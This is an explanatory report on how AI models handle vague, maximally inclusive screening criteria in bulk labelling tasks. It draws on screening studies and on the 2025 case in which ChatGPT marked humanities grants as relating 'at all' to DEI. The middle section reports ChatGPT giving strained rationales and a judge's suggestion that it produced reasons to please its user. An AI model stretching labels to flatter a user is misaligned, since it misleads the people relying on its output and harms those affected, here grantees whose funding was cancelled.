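# How AI assistants should respond to vague, maximally inclusive screening criteria in bulk tasks

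## Screening many items against one written criterion

Screening means sorting items by whether each one meets a written criterion. People have long done this by hand, but they now give much of it to language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user supplies the items and a criterion of a sentence or a paragraph, and the model labels each item yes or no. A bulk request may cover a few hundred items or many thousands.

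Some criteria, such as "published after 2020", leave little to interpret. Maximally inclusive criteria, such as "relates at all to climate", are at the other end of the range. An item meets one if it has any connection to the category, however slight. In 2025, ChatGPT screened a large set of humanities grants against a criterion of this type.

The best-studied case is the systematic review, a study that tries to gather all the research on a question. Reviewers run a broad database search, then check the title and abstract of every result against their criteria. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite a measurement of about 89 seconds of human work per paper. Lawsuits also require screening, because each side has to find and hand over the documents that bear on the dispute ("responsive" documents, to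 lawyers). Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-analysed a test in which the law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI tool over 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Customer complaints are a third case. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes a growing body of work that uses language models to sort complaints by product or issue.

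### One item per call, or the whole file

A bulk request can reach a model one item at a time or all at once. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for database tools that filter rows by a condition in plain language. A tool can send the model one row with the condition, get back "true" or "false", and repeat, so filtering a thousand rows takes a thousand calls. Or it can put all the rows in one prompt and ask which of them match. Only one of the systems reviewed in the paper used the second method. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) also describes one call per row as the usual practice.

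A single call is a request in which the model sees one item and returns one answer, with nobody there to reply. The simplest version in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a title, an abstract and the criteria, and tells it to output either "include" or "exclude". Each paper gets a new call, so the model can't see the other papers, its earlier answers or how many papers it has already included.

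Some single calls let the model express doubt in more detail. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool whose prompt asks for a probability of inclusion, a list of reasons and the passages that support them, and adds the instruction "when in doubt, include". The tool saves the answers in a spreadsheet, where human reviewers can see any doubts about a paper. A doubt about the criterion itself would appear in the same spreadsheet, either as a remark in one row among thousands or as the same remark in every row.

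In a whole-batch task, the user attaches a file to a conversation or points an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) at a folder. The model can look at many items together, and a person usually reads the reply. *RAILS* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a whole batch of customer support tickets. The model has to work out the topics and assign each ticket to one. The prompt specifies narrow topics, such as "Refund for Damaged Item" rather than "Order Issues". A model that can see the whole file can also notice that a criterion catches half of it, which it couldn't tell from a call containing only one item.

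A model that sees the whole batch still may not be able to ask the user a question. The filter prompt in *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) shows the model a table and allows only a list of matching row numbers in reply. A program reads that list, and a question would break the program. In an agent task, the model may not even read the items side by side, since an agent can write a script that sends each row in a separate call. How the model should handle a vague criterion therefore depends on whether the output has room for a comment and whether anybody will read it in time.

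### Recall, precision, specificity and base rate

The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the category. Marking an item means labeling it "yes". Recall is the share of items in the category that the model marks, and specificity is the share of items outside the category that it leaves unmarked. Precision is the share of marked items that belong to the category.

Take 1,000 items, of which 50 belong to the category, a base rate of 5%. A model with 98% recall and 60% specificity sorts them like this:

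| | In the category | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 49 | 380 | 429 |
| Left unmarked | 1 | 570 | 571 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model has missed only one item that belongs, but just 49 of the 429 items it marked belong, so its precision is about 11%. Someone who accepts every marked item will be wrong about roughly eight in nine of them.

The trouble comes from the size of the two groups. Forty percent of 950 is a much bigger number than 98% of 50. If b is the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity, then

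precision = r·b / (r·b + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

With the same model, precision would rise to 71% at a base rate of 50% and fall to about 1.5% at a base rate of 0.6%.

Usually only a small share of the items being screened meet the criterion. Huotala and colleagues used 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The reviewers had included 12% of them overall, about 5% in two of the largest reviews and 1% in another. In the ten medical reviews that Liu and colleagues screened, 11.1% of the 9,515 abstracts were included. Cormack and Grossman mention a collection of 569,034 emails in which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic.

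The recall and specificity in the example are also plausible, at least for older models. Huotala and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo screened 22,666 papers with 97.1% recall and 37.7% specificity. In the Redgrave test, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents, the same number as in the invented example, and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's labels, the AI tool had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, so it flagged 64 of the 73 responsive documents and about 160 others.

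Models do not always over-mark, however. On the full set of 24 reviews, the nine models that Huotala and colleagues compared missed about half of the papers that the human reviewers had included. Those reviews had explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria, usually several, and a model that misjudges one of them can reject a paper that should be included. We should expect high recall with poor specificity when a criterion, or the model's interpretation of it, is broad.

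Reviewers often tolerate low precision. *SESR-Eval* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains that a missed paper is harder to recover than a wrong inclusion, because a researcher later checks the papers the model included. It suggests aiming for recall above 0.95 with precision around 0.50. At a base rate of 5%, that requires a specificity of about 95%, far above the 60% in the table. The reasoning also depends on the researcher's check, because without it every wrong inclusion would remain.

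Which items are "truly in the category" depends on who is judging. In the Redgrave test, the junior lawyers who did the first reading rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted. Cormack and Grossman note that recall and precision measure agreement with a particular assessor, and that disagreement on this scale is common among professionals. A vague criterion makes the disagreement worse. The count of 50 items in the example depends on one person's reading of the criterion, and under a looser reading many of the 380 would count as correct.

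### What changes in bulk

An assistant that misreads a vague criterion in a bulk task applies the misreading to every item, whereas misreading a vague question about one document produces a single bad answer that the person who asked sees directly.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, ran into this problem with 445 papers on using AI to generate software tests. They wanted the studies conducted in the "software industry", and the human judge picked 33. One of their models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, treated nearly any claim of relevance to industry as a sign that the study had been conducted there. Accepting every paper that either this model or GPT-4.1 mini included would have given them 228. They instead required three models to agree, which reduced the number to 43. Models can also read a criterion too narrowly. One model classified Volvo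 Trucks as outside the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Mistakes of either kind add up rather than cancel out as the number of papers grows.

Differences between human readers give a group some protection against individual errors. Huotala and colleagues refer to the Condorcet jury theorem, which covers majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and larger groups do better. Three independent readers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Running one model three times on one reading of the criterion adds almost nothing, because the errors are not independent. Using different models may not help much either, because they share a lot of training data and their errors are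 probably correlated. The high agreement that Huotala and colleagues measured between models could mean that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

People use screening tools to avoid reading everything, and checking every label would give back most of the time saved. At 89 seconds per paper, a person needs about 25 hours to screen 1,000 papers. *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that typically screens 100 to 300 papers a minute, so it would take between three and ten minutes. Cost hardly limits the use of these tools. When Liu and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the 13% of abstracts on which a cheap model was least confident, the recheck cost about $4.

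The amount of reading left for people after screening varies a good deal. In the Redgrave test, documents the AI tool picked counted as ready to hand over without a lawyer's review, while the older machine-learning process also needed a junior lawyer to agree. In a systematic review, researchers read the papers the model marked but may never see the ones it left out.

### Three ways to respond

Screening studies use "flag" to mean marking an item, as when Mäntylä and colleagues write that a model "flagged the study for inclusion". In discussions of how an assistant should behave, it means pointing out a problem to the user. From here on, this report uses "mark" for items and "flag" for pointing out problems with a criterion, even where a source uses "flag" for items.

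A model that receives a vague or very wide criterion along with a pile of items can do one of three things:

- Comply. It applies the criterion as written and returns the labels.
- Comply and flag. It returns the labels and also tells the user that the criterion is vague or too wide, for instance that it would catch items with only a passing connection to the category.
- Ask first. It puts a clarifying question to the user, to learn what the category was meant to cover, and screens once it has an answer.

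Each approach has a drawback, whether wrong labels, unneeded warnings or delay. The rules that AI developers publish for their models leave room for all three. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, that a request should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user's way. It should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the document also lists asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful.

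When a model screens an item in a single call that accepts only "include" or "exclude", it can't add a warning, and nobody would be there to answer a question. It may be possible to ask earlier. In the tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin*, a language model turns the user's criteria into a screening prompt, which the user can review and edit before the batch runs. At that point, the user can still answer a question about what the category means.

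## The humanities grants that ChatGPT screened in 2025

In March 2025 Justin Fox, a US government employee, asked ChatGPT whether each of more than a thousand grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The NEH is a federal agency that funds scholarly research, archives, museum exhibits and public programs. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded during the Biden administration.

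Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild, and several grantees sued, and Judge McMahon ordered the government to hand over the documents behind the cancellations, including the prompt, ChatGPT's answers, and the spreadsheets that Fox built from them. The plaintiffs won on 7 May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes the screening in enough detail that outsiders can follow it almost step by step.

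### Staff ratings and a keyword list

In two executive orders on 20 January 2025, President Trump told agencies to end grants related to DEI and "environmental justice", as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman at the time of the cancellations, explained the ratings in the American Historical Association's *Videotaped Deposition of Michael P. McDonald* (2026). A high rating meant that NEH would probably want to cancel the grant. The categories were loose, but the scale allowed for weak connections, and McDonald took a second look at the grants rated medium or low. He used the executive order's definition of gender ideology and also worked from the orders on environmental justice,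 although he couldn't recall their wording.

Fox worked for DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Trump had created in January. He and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had administered grants or judged humanities projects before. By then Fox had searched the grant descriptions for keywords from a list he labelled "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective.

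The first entry under "Craziest Grants" in the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 9* (2026) is the fifth season of *Poetry in America*, a public television series. According to its description, poets and guests of various "ages, professions, and backgrounds" explore American poetry. The same category includes a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde National Park with Native American guides. A keyword search can find such descriptions, but its only basis for marking them is the matching word.

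On 13 March NEH sent its staff ratings to Fox and Cavanaugh. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable.

### The prompt

For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from NEH's spreadsheet and asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the plaintiffs, also includes the prompt's last sentence, which McMahon leaves out and which told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

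Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The model's only information about each grant was its description. Fox and Cavanaugh had little more. Cavanaugh, who considered the descriptions thorough, testified that they read neither the grant applications nor the projects' websites.

ChatGPT followed the format only loosely. Its answer about a history of the plastics industry is about 178 characters long and contains the banned phrase "this description". Its answer about an archive of Egyptian monuments is more than 300 characters long. Fox may have added the ban partway through, after seeing too many answers that began the same way, but the length limit was in the version of the prompt that McMahon quotes.

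In the answers quoted in the ruling, ChatGPT never questions the criterion or mentions that DEI could mean several things. The format didn't encourage such a remark, though "Yes, but only loosely, through public access" would have fit in 120 characters.

The broad question seems to have suited Fox. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI", which is close to what the prompt asked for. A model that applied the DEI label generously was therefore doing roughly what he wanted, at least for grants with some real connection to DEI. This makes the case weaker evidence that the model misunderstood its user than it appears from the oddest answers.

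### One conversation or many

It is unclear whether Fox opened a new chat for each grant or used a single long conversation. McMahon writes that Fox submitted each description with a standard prompt, and The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Federal Government Used ChatGPT for Decision to Cut Grant* reports more than 1,100 prompts in the court filing, so he evidently sent the descriptions one at a time. McMahon doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT either.

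How we should read the answers depends on whether they came from separate chats or one long chat. Separate chats would have worked like single calls. In one long chat, the model would have had its earlier answers in context, and a run of "Yes" answers could have made more of them likely.

Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the "repeated requests" that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him. That explanation works only if the model had access to the earlier requests, either in the same chat or through a memory feature. If every grant went into a fresh chat with no memory, any push toward "Yes" had to come from the prompt and the description. McMahon wrote that the behavior "would hardly be surprising" but cited no test of it. A simple first test would be to run the same descriptions in one chat and then in separate chats.

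### The reasons ChatGPT gave

"How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the project in one sentence and added "#DEI" at the end, without explaining how the project related to DEI.

Another project aimed to recover ancient texts ascribed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. Much of the work was technical, including multispectral imaging, which can make faded writing readable. ChatGPT justified marking the project with one sentence about the insight it would offer into Jewish thought. There is some connection here, since the texts belong to a religious minority's history, but it has little to do with the work the researchers proposed.

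The University of Minnesota wanted to digitise flap books from its library of medical history and keep their interactive parts working on screen. ChatGPT wrote that this would fill a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The reasoning seems to link digitising to access, access to inclusivity, and inclusivity to the "I" in DEI. Nearly any project that makes something available to the public could count as DEI by the same reasoning.

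ChatGPT judged that many of the grants met the criterion. The American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026) prints its reasons next to the grant descriptions. A project to digitise the papers of Thomas Gage, a British general in colonial North America, counted because it would promote "inclusivity and diversity in historical research". A Roswell museum's project to clean and rehouse objects after a flood counted because the grant would support a collections intern.

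McMahon picked her examples to support a ruling, so they don't show how often ChatGPT's reasons were this thin. The opening rows of Exhibit 21 are a slightly better guide, because they come in order. Of the first 21 grants, eight explicitly concern Native peoples, other ethnic minorities, or women and people of colour in early film. The other 13 are for conserving, cataloguing or digitising collections, or training people to look after them. A few of these mention "underserved" or "under-resourced" institutions, which some readers would accept as a link to DEI. But these rows seem to come mostly from NEH's preservation grants, where the argument from access is unusually easy to make, and the proportions may differ elsewhere.

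ChatGPT did not apply the argument consistently. It marked the Philosophy and Literature Circle, a reading and discussion program in Texas, because participants would exchange ideas and develop critical thinking. It answered "No" for a program in which veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas would read and discuss books about war. It explained that the project "focuses on veterans".

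Judge McMahon compares the West Texas program, which ChatGPT did not mark, with a grant for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, which it did, and argues that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference. Neither a narrow nor a broad reading of DEI produces all of ChatGPT's labels. Someone who takes DEI to mean any focus on a minority group would label those two grants as ChatGPT did, but would leave the Philosophy and Literature Circle and General Gage's papers unmarked. Someone who counts anything that widens access or participation would mark all four.

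### How many grants ChatGPT marked

The ChatGPT spreadsheet has 1,162 grant descriptions, in rows 2 to 1163. The American Council of Learned Societies gives the same total. The figure of 1,163 presumably comes from treating the last row number as a count.

McMahon also writes that 1,057 grants were identified as related to DEI and terminated for that reason. This number comes from the government's list of terminated grants, which combines ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, so the 91% found by dividing it by 1,162 does not measure the share of grants that ChatGPT marked.

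According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox recorded a grant as involving DEI whenever the staff had considered it at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. The American Historical Association's *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026) includes a cancelled grant whose only stated reason is "NEH identified DEI involvement." A grant like that counts toward the 1,057 even without a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

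The 1,057 may also leave out grants that ChatGPT marked. Fox (2025) attached two lists to *NEH Grants*, an email of 19 March to NEH's leaders. One list had all the not-applicable grants that DOGE had marked, and the other was limited to grants that had not expired. ChatGPT could answer "Yes" for an expired grant, but there would have been nothing left to cancel.

The true share could therefore be above or below 91%. McMahon gives no total for the "Yes" answers, but there must be several hundred, because the ruling describes "hundreds of instances" in which ChatGPT's reason rested only on race, gender or another protected trait. Counting the "Yes" rows in the original spreadsheet would determine the true share.

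Even an exact count wouldn't give the precision, because here too it depends on who is judging. Fox told NEH that its staff had rated every grant on the two attached lists as not applicable. By the staff's ratings, ChatGPT's precision on those lists was zero. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Fox how he decided what was a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". On that reading, many of ChatGPT's marks were correct, though its mark on the history of plastics still seems wrong.

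### From the spreadsheet to the cancellations

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into spreadsheets with a "Yes / No DEI?" column and a "DEI Rationale" column. He then combined them with the grants that NEH staff had rated. He entered all the staff's at-risk grants as DEI, which removed the distinction between low and high ratings.

In the email of 19 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE had marked the not-applicable grants "upon review" and didn't mention ChatGPT. McDonald testified that he never knew ChatGPT had been involved and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

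McDonald noticed that some of the reasons were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that wherever the stated rationale made clear a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". ChatGPT's short explanations helped him here, because a bare "Yes" would have given him nothing to dispute. But McDonald also told Fox that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation.

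The plaintiffs' lawyers showed McDonald several of the answers at his deposition. He agreed that the one about the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant". He also disagreed with marking a project to digitise African American newspapers from California and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana during Reconstruction. Fox thought ChatGPT had been right about the documentary, because the film focused on "a singular race".

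McDonald associated DEI with advancing a particular social or political point of view, while Fox considered a focus on an ethnic group enough. The documentary is a borderline item because its label depends on which man's definition is used. Their disagreement emerged only in 2026, when lawyers questioned them, although either man could have explained his definition in a sentence or two before the screening began.

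Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". The record gave the government some basis for arguing that people made the decisions, because Fox and Cavanaugh chose the tool, wrote the question, built the lists and overruled McDonald. But McMahon found no sign that they had meaningfully checked the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

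It is harder to say how much ChatGPT's answers changed which grants were cancelled. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, some 420 more than the 1,057 that it both marked as DEI and terminated. Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, recalled that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald understood the aim as a "clean slate". A grant could therefore be cancelled even if ChatGPT answered "No". Better labels might have removed some bad reasons from the spreadsheet but left many of the same grants on the list.

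Fox sent the termination notices himself, over McDonald's typed signature. One version told grantees that their awards no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and cited the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or include ChatGPT's explanation, so grantees could not point out that a label was wrong. Fortune's (2026) report on the lawsuit covered one of the cancelled awards, a $350,000 heating and cooling grant.

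### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because officials selected grants for the viewpoints they seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment, because officials used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants.
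- DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants.

The judge ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The order did not require immediate payment.

The government had defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the President's directives and reduce spending. Its lawyers argued that a new administration may change funding priorities, that the government does not have to subsidise every form of protected speech, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. They also argued that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government. They did not dispute that officials had ended grants because they thought the grants were related to DEI. McMahon accepted that an administration may set lawful priorities for future grants,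 but found that this did not allow DOGE to cancel existing ones because of their viewpoints.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context and inform the stated reasons. McMahon understood this as an attempt to blame the model for any unlawful classification, and rejected it. She reasoned that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that the government was responsible for its classifications once officials adopted them. Fox had also testified that he did nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race.

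The accuracy of the labels barely affected the legal result. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," McMahon wrote, because the harm came from cancelling grants over a perceived link to DEI. By that reasoning, a careful prompt with a precise definition would have produced an equally unlawful list, so the ruling is not a precedent against vague prompts or against screening with language models in general. The plaintiffs also brought claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The quality of the screening might have mattered more for those claims, but McMahon did not decide them.

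In 2025 McMahon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about the wider dismantling of NEH, including closed programs and staff cuts. The plaintiffs appealed on 1 August, and on 11 September the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, declined to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After the May 2026 ruling, the American Council of Learned Societies said it was continuing that appeal. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the decision on the grants.

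## What "relates at all" lets in

Fox's question about the humanities grants was too broad because it didn't define DEI and because it accepted any connection to DEI, however slight. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. Both are easier to see in a criterion about a less contested subject, such as "relates at all to climate change".

### Vagueness, ambiguity and generality

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. A 600-page report is long and a three-page report isn't, but nobody can say exactly how many pages make a report long. A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings. "Mercury" is a metal and a planet, and someone who wants studies of one will want almost none of the studies of the other. A word is general if it has a single meaning that covers many different things. "Animal" includes whales, wasps and tapeworms, yet biologists rarely argue over whether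 something is an animal.

The user can clarify "mercury" by adding one word. "Long" needs a cut-off, and any cut-off will be a bit arbitrary. "Animal" may need no clarification. If a user asks for every paper about an animal and the assistant marks 900 out of 1,000, the criterion has worked as long as the user wanted all 900.

"Climate change" is a general term that covers ice cores, carbon taxes and failed harvests. It is also vague at the edges, where a reader has to decide whether a paper about one hot summer concerns the climate or only the weather. And it is slightly ambiguous, because geologists use it for the ice ages, while newspapers nearly always use it for the warming that people are causing now. "DEI" is more ambiguous. McDonald's and Fox's definitions of it almost describe two different categories.

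"Relates" is a very general verb. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026) quotes a legal dictionary that defines "relate" as "to stand in some relation" or "to have bearing or concern", among other things. Causing something, resembling it, citing it and standing next to it would all fit.

Adding "at all" makes the criterion less vague. "Strongly related to climate change" leaves the reader to decide how strong the connection must be, while "related at all" sets the cut-off just above zero. That cut-off is exact in principle, but almost everything is connected to climate change in some way.

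### The chain from an item to the category

A request can be broad because its category is undefined or because it accepts any connection to the category, and either can occur without the other. "Is mainly about DEI" requires a strong connection but doesn't define DEI. "Relates at all to the Paris Agreement" names a specific treaty but accepts any connection to it.

The connection can be direct, or it can run through other things. Write x for the item and C for the category. The item qualifies if there is a chain

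x – y₁ – y₂ – … – C

in which each neighbouring pair stands in some relation. A criterion can restrict this chain by limiting the kinds of relation that count, for instance to "causes" and "refers to". It can also limit the number of links. If P is the set of permitted relations and k is the longest permitted chain, then x qualifies when a chain of at most k links, all of kinds in P, joins x to C. "Relates at all" specifies neither P nor k.

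Without those limits, the number of qualifying items grows very fast. If each thing has direct links to ten others, three links reach up to 1,000 things and six reach up to a million. Real connections overlap, so the true numbers would be smaller, but a language model knows far more than ten facts about most subjects.

Long chains of connections still count under "relates at all", even though they are weak. Suppose each link halves the strength of the connection, so that a chain of n links has strength 0.5ⁿ. A user who requires a strength of at least 0.3 gets only direct links, and one who requires at least 0.1 gets chains of up to three links. A user who writes "at all" accepts any strength above zero, so chains of every length qualify, because 0.5ⁿ is never zero. The halving is arbitrary, but the result is the same as long as each link keeps some of the strength.

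### Ten abstracts and five criteria

Here are five criteria for climate change, from the widest to the narrowest:

- Any link: some chain of relations, of any kind and length, joins the item to climate change.
- One step: the item's subject directly affects climate change or changes because of it, or the text refers to it.
- Mentions: the text refers to climate change, in those words or in others that plainly mean it.
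- Discusses: the text contains a finding or an argument about climate change.
- Mainly about: climate change is the main subject.

An item that meets one of these criteria also meets all the wider ones. The ten abstracts below are invented, and the right-hand column gives the narrowest criterion each one meets.

| | Abstract | Narrowest criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We used herbarium records to date the flowering of 40 alpine plants. Climate change has moved it forward by nine days. | Mainly about |
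| 2 | We asked officials in 12 coastal towns how they are planning for rising seas. | Mainly about |
| 3 | Summer weather explains most of the variation in Bordeaux wine prices. Climate change has made good vintages more common. | Discusses |
| 4 | We surveyed 900 homeowners who bought heat pumps. Most wanted to save money. A wish to cut carbon emissions came third. | Discusses |
| 5 | We tested a sensor that finds cracks in concrete dams. It may prove useful as climate change alters river flows. | Mentions |
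| 6 | Pupils learned fractions faster from worksheets on familiar topics, such as football, pets and climate change. | Mentions |
| 7 | We redesigned a kiln so that it makes cement with 12% less fuel. | One step |
| 8 | We identify the owners of the coal mines of South Wales between 1850 and 1900. | Any link |
| 9 | We catalogue the drawings in the margins of a fourteenth-century psalter. | Any link |
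| 10 | We prove a new bound on the gaps between certain prime numbers. | Any link |

The psalter qualifies under "any link" because its makers wrote on parchment, parchment comes from animals such as calves, and cattle give off methane. Prime numbers qualify because they are useful in encryption, encryption runs on computers, and computers use electricity. These are poor reasons, but each link is true. ChatGPT connected digitising flap books to inclusivity through a similar chain of links.

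Several of the labels are open to dispute. Burning Welsh coal warmed the planet, so a reader would put abstract 8 one step away from climate change if they took its subject to be the mines, but not if they took it to be the owners. Someone could also argue that abstract 4 is about shopping, with emissions as one answer on a form. Abstract 2 never uses the words "climate change", so a keyword search would miss one of the only two items that are mainly about it.

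The next table shows how many abstracts meet each criterion. The last column repeats the count for a narrower category, "cutting greenhouse-gas emissions", which is what some users mean when they ask about climate.

| Criterion | Climate change | Cutting greenhouse-gas emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Any link | 10 | 10 |
| One step | 7 | 2 |
| Mentions | 6 | 1 |
| Discusses | 4 | 1 |
| Mainly about | 2 | 0 |

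The list is invented, so the proportions mean little, but the first row would probably look the same for any list. When every chain counts, defining the category better removes no items. From the second row down, both the category and the required connection change the result. Limiting the chain to one step reduces the count from ten to seven, and narrowing the category then reduces it to two.

Most people who write "relates at all to climate change" would probably expect to get the cement kiln paper but not the psalter paper, so the ordinary meaning of the phrase is close to "one step". A model that treats the question as a request to find a connection can apply "any link" instead, because it is good at finding connections.

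### How judges have limited "relate to"

American judges have worked on the same problem for decades because Congress often uses the phrase. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on workplace pension and health plans, overrides state laws insofar as they "relate to" such plans. For years the Supreme Court stressed the breadth of this wording, calling it "deliberately expansive".

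The Court narrowed its reading of "relate to" in 1995, in *Travelers*. New York had required hospitals to add surcharges of 9% to 24% to the bills of patients with commercial insurance, but not to the bills of patients with Blue Cross and Blue Shield. The surcharges raised the price of commercial insurance, which gave benefit plans a reason to buy from Blue Cross and Blue Shield instead. The Court let the law stand. It reasoned that if higher costs were enough of a connection, ERISA might override even a state's standards for medical care. A 2016 opinion reproduced on FindLaw quotes the Court's refusal to extend "relate to" to "the furthest stretch of its indeterminacy". Judges were to consider ERISA's purpose and the state law's effect on plans.

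The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) applied this approach in *California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement v. Dillingham Construction*. California let contractors on public projects pay a lower wage only to apprentices from approved training programs, some of which were ERISA plans. The Court decided that the law did not "relate to" the plans, because it changed their incentives without dictating their choices. It recognised that a state law can relate to a plan by having either a "reference to" it or a "connection with" it. To count as having a reference, the law had to act only on ERISA plans or be unable to operate unless such plans existed. Abstract 6, with its worksheets, would fail any test like that.

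Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the Court should admit its first approach had been wrong. By his count, the Court had already decided 14 cases on what ERISA overrides, and the law was still unclear. He wrote that applying "relate to" as written was "a project doomed to failure", because, "as many a curbstone philosopher has observed, everything is related to everything else." He called the wording an "illusory test", unless judges were willing to override far more state law than any sensible person could have intended. The same reasoning applies to a screening criterion. If a literal reading would select every item in the file, the user almost certainly meant something else, since nobody needs help to select everything.

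Judges who look to the purpose of the law can still disagree about the answer. The 2016 case, *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*, concerned a Vermont law requiring health insurers to report their claims data to the state. The trial judge considered the effect on benefit plans peripheral, a divided appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with the appeals court by six votes to two. Vermont's law was a borderline item, and experienced judges labelled it differently even with full briefs from both sides.

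In the *Chevron* case, the phrase came from another statute, which lets companies move a lawsuit to federal court if it is "for or relating to" work they did under federal officers. A Louisiana parish had sued Chevron over how it produced oil during the Second World War, when the company was also refining aviation fuel for the military. The U.S. Supreme Court found the relationship close enough. It held that a connection can be indirect and can depend on somebody else's decisions, as this one did, because the government allocated the crude oil among refineries. But the ordinary meaning excludes a connection that is "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". We wouldn't say that someone is "related to Joe" because both descend from Adam and Eve, or that a butterfly's wings "relate to" next week's weather.

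Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, seems to have moved to this view of the ordinary meaning of "relate to" from a much wider one. In *Gobeille*, he had complained that the Court "abandoned efforts to give its text its ordinary meaning" when it narrowed the ERISA clause. Justice Jackson agreed that Chevron should win but wanted a stricter test, under which the federal work must have caused the conduct that the lawsuit is about. In terms of the chain, Thomas limits how remote the connection can be, while Jackson limits the kind of relation. Chevron wins under either test, but the difference would matter in other lawsuits.

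We can't apply the *Chevron* reading directly to Fox's wording. Neither statute says "at all", and a user who adds those words is plainly asking for weaker connections than "relating to" alone would include. The examples still help with the most remote connections, since it is hard to believe that someone who writes "related at all to Joe" has Adam and Eve in mind either.

Lawyers also meet the phrase when they ask the other side for documents. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a request to describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity". The federal court in Kansas has repeatedly objected to requests for all documents "relating to" a broad subject, but has accepted the same words when they are attached to something specific, such as one contract or one event. The party receiving the request can object before anyone starts to search.

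### Relevance in search tests

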